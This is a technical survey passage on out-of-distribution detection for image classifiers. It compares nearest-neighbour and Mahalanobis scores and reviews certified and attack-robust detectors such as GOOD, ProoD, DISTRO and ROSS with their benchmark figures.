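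In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) changed the loss specifically to improve nearest-neighbour distances. An ordinary classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of all the features. Their network adds up only the s largest terms for each class, during both training and prediction. Each class can therefore rely on a small set of relevant features, some of which it can share with other classes.

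On CIFAR-100 with an ordinary network, the average FPR95 was 56.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 47.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. With the new training method, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 31.3%, and classification accuracy was almost the same (75.6% compared with 75.1%). With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell from 18.5% to 15.0% on OOD sets that differ greatly from CIFAR-10, and from 58.3% to 50.1% on more similar ones.

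Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gain to a lower-dimensional space. Their theorem bounds the error in estimating density from nearest neighbours by a term of order (k/N)^(1/d), plus one that depends only on k, where N is the number of training images and d the number of features. The first term grows with d but levels off quickly. For k = 200 and N = 50,000, it is 0.58 in 10 dimensions, 0.90 in 50 and 0.99 in 512. A detector would have to work in very few dimensions to benefit much from this effect.

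Their detector, however, uses the complete feature vector, rescaled to unit length, to compute the distance, including the features that a class ignores. The improvement must therefore come from how the new loss arranges the features, not from a shorter vector. The loss may make the data vary in fewer directions.

Capping unusually high activations can also improve detection, because OOD images can produce extreme values in a few features. When Sun and colleagues combined this method with their score, the FPR95 of their contrastive ImageNet network fell from 38.5% to 26.5%, with the same distance and no retraining.

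### How the ranking depends on the test

Sun and colleagues concluded that the nearest-neighbour score is better than Mahalanobis distance, while Müller and Hein found the reverse on average. Both studies include an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and one trained with a supervised contrastive loss, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet.

| Study and network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length | Nearest neighbour |
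|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, ordinary | 87.4% | | 54.7% |
| Müller and Hein, ordinary | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, contrastive | | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Müller and Hein, contrastive | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |

Several differences could explain the conflict. The networks have different weights, and the ordinary one is more accurate in the later study (80.9% versus 75.1%). The OOD sets only partly overlap. The Mahalanobis scores may also differ, since detectors that use this distance can vary in their features and clusters. The original 2018 version used features from several layers, whereas Müller and Hein use only the last one before the class scores. For the contrastive network, Sun and colleagues used the SSD detector, which Sehwag and colleagues designed to treat all the training data as a single cluster. Müller and Hein use one average for each of the 1,000 classes.

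The ranking can also change between OOD sets for a single network. On the CIFAR-10 network with the ordinary loss, Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five OOD sets but the higher average:

| OOD set | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average of all five sets | 37.9% | 29.2% |

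An average over OOD sets weights each set equally, but a deployed system may not encounter house numbers and scenes equally often. If most of its OOD inputs resembled house numbers, Mahalanobis distance would be the better choice for this network.

Swapping the normal and OOD datasets can matter just as much. The SSD detector had an AUROC of 90.6% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, but only 69.6% with the two swapped. With ImageNet as normal data, its AUROC was 99.1% against images of house numbers but 45.2%, worse than chance, against ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Mahalanobis distance with supervised features reached 75.5% on ImageNet-O.

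Errors in the OOD sets can also distort the figures. Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. If 10% of an OOD set were in-distribution, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those images and so have an FPR95 of 9.5%. The best average in the 44-network study was 17.7%, so mislabelled images could account for a noticeable part of that error. On NINCO, which has no such images, the average gain from normalizing to unit length was 10.9 points, larger than the gain on the five sets together.

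The comparison also depends on how parameters and test sets are chosen. The nearest-neighbour score needs a value of k, and β scaling needs a value of β. Sun and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues select these values without using the OOD test sets, which makes their error rates more realistic than those of a detector tuned on the test images. But researchers develop and compare methods on the same few public OOD sets, so a method may suit those sets better than new ones.

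All the distances in these experiments are Euclidean, in some cases after rescaling the vectors or the directions. The experiments therefore do not show whether Manhattan distance or another Lp distance would work better on the same features. Scaling the vectors to unit Euclidean length does not resolve this, because vectors with the same Euclidean length can have very different Manhattan lengths.

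## Certified out-of-distribution detection in the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm

The benchmarks above use unaltered images, but an attacker can alter an OOD image so that a detector accepts it. Outlier exposure, a common defence against overconfidence, trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on a large collection of unrelated images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) tested a network trained this way, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as OOD data. Its AUROC was 97.3% on unaltered images. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.01, or two and a half grey levels, reduced the AUROC to 0.0%, which means that nearly every altered house number received a higher confidence than nearly every normal photograph.

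### Guaranteed AUROC

Most of the detectors in this section score an image by the classifier's confidence, which is its highest class probability. A certificate for such a detector is an upper bound on the confidence at every point in a ball around an OOD image. The predicted label may change inside the ball, as long as the confidence stays low.

Let c(x) be the confidence on a normal image x, and let C(z) be the proven upper bound on the confidence in the ball around an OOD image z. The guaranteed AUROC is the probability that c(x) is greater than C(z) for a random normal image x and a random OOD image z. Suppose two normal images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two OOD images have confidences of 0.5 and 0.2 with upper bounds of 0.8 and 0.4. The ordinary AUROC is 100%, because both normal images have higher confidence than both OOD images. The guaranteed AUROC is 75%, because the confidence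 of 0.6 is below the bound of 0.8 in one of the four pairs.

The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC that researchers measure under attack. A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of zero, because the only known bound on its confidence is 100%. A detector that scored images at random would have a guaranteed AUROC of 50%, because no change to the image could affect the score. A guarantee below 50% is therefore weak, although it rules out the near-total failure of outlier exposure.

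The measure doesn't alter normal images, so it doesn't cover attackers who try to trigger false alarms. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that some small changes make a normal image so unusual that a detector may be right to flag it.

### GOOD: training on a bound in the maximum norm

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced a training method called GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. It uses interval bound propagation to bound the differences between class scores over a maximum-norm ball. If u_kl is the upper bound on the score of class k minus the score of class l, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

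max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl),

where u_kk is zero. With ten classes, the confidence can never be below 10%. If no score can exceed any other by more than 0.97, it can never be above 22.7%.

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a chimpanzee shown to networks trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified it as a dog with 100% confidence. Outlier exposure reduced the confidence to 15%, but a maximum-norm change of at most 0.01 raised it back to 100%. A network trained with GOOD had 12% confidence on the original image and 15% on the altered one, and its certificate guarantees confidence below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the original in the maximum norm.

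The training loss adds a penalty for OOD images to the usual classification loss for normal ones. The penalty is ln(u²/2 + 1), where u is the largest bound on any score difference. The logarithm is necessary because u can start several orders of magnitude above the classification loss. When u is small, the penalty is close to u²/2, which keeps pushing the scores together.

For CIFAR-10, applying this penalty to every OOD training image made the network less confident on normal images too, because the OOD images came from 80 Million Tiny Images and still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained GOOD80, which applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of OOD images in each batch that are easiest to certify. For the other 20%, it penalizes confidence only on the unaltered image. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, this raised the AUROC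 on unaltered images from 70.0% to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The paper compares this with 71.2% for a classifier certified around normal images with interval bound propagation, at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255. GOOD can be more accurate because its bounds apply only around OOD images, so the network doesn't have to keep its prediction constant around normal ones.

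### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

Meinke and colleagues moved the certificate to a second, smaller network. Their method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an image x is in-distribution. For K classes, the final probability of class y is

q(x) × p(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where p(y|x) is the classifier's own probability. When q is 1 the classifier decides alone, and when q is 0 every class has probability 1/K. Since p(y|x) cannot exceed 1, the confidence in a ball is at most

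1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (largest q in the ball).

For example, if interval bound propagation shows that q stays below 0.2, a ten-class model has a confidence of at most 28%. The proof does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier can be a deep network too large for useful interval bounds. The discriminator has only five convolutional layers, and certifying it requires one upper bound per image instead of one for every pair of classes.

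The discriminator never changes the predicted label, because it scales all the classifier's probabilities by the same factor and then adds the same constant to each. On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, then freeze it and train the classifier on the combined probabilities with outlier exposure. The classifier already has low confidence on unaltered OOD images, and the discriminator limits the combined confidence on altered ones, where the classifier may fail.

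This combination loses part of the discriminator's guarantee. A normal image's confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q(x), the same expression as the bound for an OOD image. A normal image's confidence can therefore exceed an OOD image's bound only if the discriminator already separates the two, so ProoD's guaranteed AUROC can never be higher than the discriminator's own. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 62.9% and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1%, while the full model had 89.8% and 46.1%.

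A shift Δ controls this trade-off by multiplying the odds q/(1 − q) by e^Δ. Suppose q is 0.5 for a normal image and at most 0.3 around an OOD image, and the classifier is 90% confident about the normal image. Without a shift, the normal image has a final confidence of 50%, above the OOD bound of 37%. With Δ = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, the confidence rises to 86% but the bound rises to 91%, so the normal image is no longer guaranteed to rank above the OOD image. The shift brings both values of q close to 1, which gives the classifier more influence over the ranking.

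### Confidence far from the training data

A ball of radius 0.01 covers only images close to a given OOD image, but ordinary ReLU networks also fail far from all the data, where their confidence almost always approaches 100%. Along a straight line out from the origin, the network eventually becomes a linear function, so the gaps between class scores usually grow in proportion to the distance. In a two-class network, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

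ProoD prevents this by making every weight in the discriminator's last layer negative. The units feeding that layer use ReLU, so their outputs are never negative. If at least one of these outputs keeps growing along the line, the discriminator's output falls without limit, q approaches zero, and the confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked. The practical benefit for images is limited because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

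In 2020, Meinke and Hein obtained a similar guarantee by building a distance into the model. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), estimates the densities of normal and OOD data with mixtures of Gaussians and uses them to set the confidence. Where the normal density is much lower than the OOD density, the model assigns almost the same probability to every class.

A Gaussian's density depends only on the distance from its centre, so the triangle inequality gives a certificate. In a one-dimensional example, the normal and OOD densities are both centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2. An input at 10 that moves by at most 2 stays between 8 and 12, where the normal density is at most e⁻³²/√(2π) and the OOD density is at least e⁻¹⁸/(2√(2π)). If both kinds of input are equally common, the probability that the input is normal stays below two in a million throughout this range.

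Bitterwolf and colleagues describe CCU's threat model as a Euclidean ball rescaled to fit the data, like Mahalanobis distance. CCU certifies low confidence around uniform noise images and falling confidence far from the data. It gives no useful guarantee for photographs that resemble the training data, because Gaussian mixtures are too simple to describe such images. In maximum-norm balls of radius 0.01, CCU's guaranteed AUROC was zero even on uniform noise, where attacks left the AUROC at 100.0%. The rescaling is one likely reason, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. A change that alternates from pixel to pixel can therefore be tiny in the maximum norm but large in a distance fitted to photographs.

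### DISTRO: smoothing the confidence in the Euclidean norm

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, sought a certificate that works for any network without retraining. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and average the resulting class probabilities. The average for any class changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. If the highest average is p, and p is above 1/2, the smoothing certificate has radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Multiplying the two shows that the smoothed confidence within that radius is at most

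p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, the radius is 0.03 and the bound is 80%. Above p = 0.66, the bound exceeds 100% and does not constrain the confidence. Because the radius grows with p, the bound at σ = 0.12 is below 100% only for radii up to about 0.05. The OOD images with the largest certified balls are also those that the network most confidently mistakes for a known class.

The full method, DISTRO, passes each noisy image through one step of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. It also includes ProoD's discriminator, which supplies a separate maximum-norm certificate. The denoiser considerably improved results on normal images. At σ = 0.12, 82.8% of CIFAR-10 test images received the correct label and a certified radius above zero with DISTRO, compared with 33.9% with ProoD.

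This paper's Euclidean version of guaranteed AUROC is not comparable with the maximum-norm version. Franco and colleagues replace the scores of both normal and OOD images with the bound above, which rises with p. Apart from ties, this gives the same AUROC as ranking the images by p. This AUROC therefore measures how well the detector separates images under random noise, and it does not depend on an attack budget. Images with p at or below 1/2 receive a score of 0, as if they were certain to be OOD, although there is no proof about the points around them.

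A guarantee at a fixed radius is possible for these images too, because the limit on how fast the smoothed confidence can change holds for every p. By the same argument as in the smoothing certificate, the smoothed confidence at distance r is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

With p = 0.2 and σ = 0.12, an OOD image would have a confidence of at most 34% within a Euclidean radius of 0.05. An AUROC computed from these upper bounds for OOD images and from the unaltered confidence for normal images would be a true Euclidean counterpart to the results for GOOD and ProoD.

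### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the AUROC before an attack, the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC under attack. GOOD100 applies the worst-case penalty to all OOD training images. The last three rows are from Franco and colleagues and show averages over several OOD sets, including easy ones such as random noise.

| Detector | Normal data | OOD data | Norm and radius | Unaltered | Guaranteed | Under attack |
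|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| GOOD100 | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| GOOD100 | MNIST digits | Letters | Maximum, 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 0.01 | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
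| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 0.01 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| ProoD | ImageNet animals | Flowers | Maximum, 0.01 | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | Several sets | Maximum, 0.01 | 98.7% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Several sets | Maximum, 0.01 | 98.7% | 59.5% | 83.2% |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Several sets | Euclidean, any above 0 | 98.7% | 89.0% | |

DISTRO's 89.0% in the Euclidean norm does not show that its guarantee is stronger than ProoD's 59.6% in the maximum norm. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of about 0.55 to cover a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.01, but with σ = 0.12 and the 10,000 noisy copies that Franco and colleagues used, no certified radius can exceed about 0.38. On ImageNet images of the usual size, the required radius would be 3.9. In the other direction, a maximum-norm certificate of radius 0.01 covers a Euclidean ball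 of radius only 0.01.

Closing this gap would require more noise. For an OOD image with p = 0.2, the fixed-radius formula at r = 0.55 gives a bound of more than 99.9% when σ is 0.12, but about 61% when σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.5, however, the detector would have to separate normal from OOD images under much heavier noise.

The effect of a given norm and radius can also depend on the data. The guarantee on house numbers is excellent even at radius 0.03, perhaps because a close-up of a digit looks little like a photograph of an animal or a vehicle. Letters are much harder to separate from MNIST digits. GOOD100 detected unaltered letters very well without having seen any in training, but its guarantee at radius 0.3 was only 3.3%. Tramèr and colleagues had found that changes of this size could make people see about a quarter of MNIST digits as other digits. Changes within the same limit can probably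 turn some letters into real digits, which a detector should accept.

These figures also do not imply good detection at a practical threshold. In tests by Franco and colleagues, the guaranteed FPR95 in the maximum norm was 100% for both ProoD and DISTRO, so the proofs could not rule out an attacker getting every OOD image accepted. GOOD80 did better, at 72.5%, but its accuracy on normal images was about five points lower.

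Training data also matter. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 with the OOD images they used for ProoD instead of its original ones. The retrained model's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 47.1%, about the same as ProoD's 46.1%, but its AUROC on unaltered images was 76.7%, 13 points below ProoD's.

The results under attack are less reliable than the guarantees. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.5% on attacked CIFAR-100 images for ACET, a method that trains on attacked OOD images. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET, used a wider set of attacks and measured 4.0%. They also found that ACET's training gave inconsistent results, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. For ProoD, the guaranteed and attacked values in their tests were within 1.4 points of each other, so a better attack or a better proof could change either value by at most that much.

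That check is much weaker for DISTRO, whose guarantee is 24 points below its result under attack. Its maximum-norm certificate comes from the discriminator and is no better than ProoD's. The denoiser raises the result under attack from 64.2% to 83.2%, but this improvement is not certified. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so a stronger attack might remove part of the gain.

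One entry in their results must be wrong, because a valid guaranteed AUROC can't exceed the AUROC under an attack at the same radius. For a retrained version of ATOM, another method that trains on attacked OOD images, they list a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% in the maximum norm and 62.8% under attack at the same radius.

### How uncertified scores hold up under attack

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a wider range of scores. One of these, fDBD, uses an estimate of the distance from a feature vector to the classifier's decision boundaries. Their method, ROSS, computes an existing score on 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough for a normal image, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the 25 scores become more consistent. The idea is that small changes to an image affect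 its score more if the image is OOD.

The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as normal data after maximum-norm attacks that make OOD images look normal.

| Score | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| ROSS with highest class probability | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

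The distance to a decision boundary was harder to manipulate than the class probability, but it still failed at 8/255. ROSS did far better, though its advantage is probably smaller than in the table, because the attacks followed the gradient of the original score. Meinke and colleagues instead attacked the final score of each detector. An attacker who knew about ROSS could average the gradient over noisy copies and target the median and the bonus together.

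Stoica and colleagues also attacked in the opposite direction, making normal images look out-of-distribution. Some detectors resist only one kind of attack. PRO searches for a small change that lowers the confidence and uses the reduced value as its score. It did better against attacks that lower scores than against those that raise them. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and fDBD as the underlying score, its AUROC at 4/255 was 38.8% against score-lowering attacks and 28.4% against score-raising ones. ROSS with the same underlying score had 57.1% and 58.5%.

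*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which introduced PRO, argues that adversarial training protects normal images from attacks that lower confidence. If the classification loss stays below ℓ for every allowed change to an image, the true class keeps a probability of at least e^(−ℓ). For example, a loss below 0.5 keeps the confidence above 60%. However, adversarial training does not prove that the loss stays below such a limit for a new image.

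The CIFAR attack comparisons by Stoica and colleagues leave out Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) studies how attacks affect detectors, including both the ordinary and the relative Mahalanobis score.

### Certifying a distance between features

As with prototype classifiers, a known Lipschitz constant L for the network turns a guarantee in feature space into one in pixel space. If an image changes by r in the Euclidean norm, its feature distance to the nearest class average, or to the k-th nearest training vector, changes by at most Lr. If an OOD image has distance D and the detector flags every image whose distance exceeds a threshold t, no change smaller than (D − t)/L can make the detector accept it.

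Mahalanobis distance needs an extra factor because it divides each direction by its standard deviation. If s is the smallest of these standard deviations, the certified radius is

s(D − t)/L.

This radius can be very small. In the earlier example of 768 variances that each fall by 1%, the smallest standard deviation is 1/46 of the largest. If the largest is 1, L is 1, the threshold is 30 and an OOD image has a Mahalanobis distance of 35, the certified Euclidean radius is 5/46, or about 0.11. On CIFAR-10, that covers a maximum-norm change of only half a grey level. Low-variance directions can help a Mahalanobis detector find OOD inputs, but they also weaken its certificate. Directly bounding the map from pixels to rescaled features could give a larger radius, because changing the pixels may move the features only slightly along those directions.

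Scaling features to unit length first, as in Mahalanobis++, can multiply distances by another factor of up to 1/a if every feature vector in the ball has length at least a. Short vectors are therefore the hardest to certify. For ordinary networks, the larger obstacle is the lack of a tight bound on L.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello et al., 2023) avoids these factors by training a network to output a distance in pixel space. The network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and learns the signed distance to the edge of the region that normal data occupy, positive inside and negative outside. A Euclidean change of size r can raise an OOD image's score by at most r, so adding r to every OOD score gives a certified AUROC for any chosen radius, with the same computation as an ordinary AUROC. If a normal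 image scores 0.3 and an OOD image scores −0.4, no Euclidean change to the OOD image smaller than 0.7 can reverse their order. This guarantee would also cover a maximum-norm change of 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

The training replaces real OOD data with artificial points, which start at random positions in the space of possible images and are moved towards the current estimate of the edge of the normal data. The network thus learns to separate normal data from points just outside it. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best such network recovers the true signed distance if the artificial points fill all the remaining space except for a narrow gap. In thousands of dimensions, no finite sample can come close to filling that space. The score also depends on the Euclidean distance between images' pixel values, which reflected the content of photographs poorly in the prototype classifiers.

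*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives a Lipschitz certificate for a detector in the Euclidean norm, but the detector is designed to find adversarial examples rather than inputs from unknown classes.

Median smoothing can certify Mahalanobis distance without a Lipschitz constant for the network, although ROSS uses it without computing a certificate. Suppose we compute the distance on many noisy copies of an OOD image. By the same argument as for Gaussian votes, moving the image by r cannot push the median below the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the original distances. With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, this is the 31st percentile. If that percentile is above the detector's threshold, the smoothed detector flags every image within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 of the original.

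Covering a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.01 on CIFAR-10 is again much harder. At σ = 0.1, it would depend on the lowest one in 66 million distances, which is far too many to sample for each image. At σ = 0.5, the 13th percentile would be enough if Mahalanobis distance still separates normal from OOD images under that much noise.
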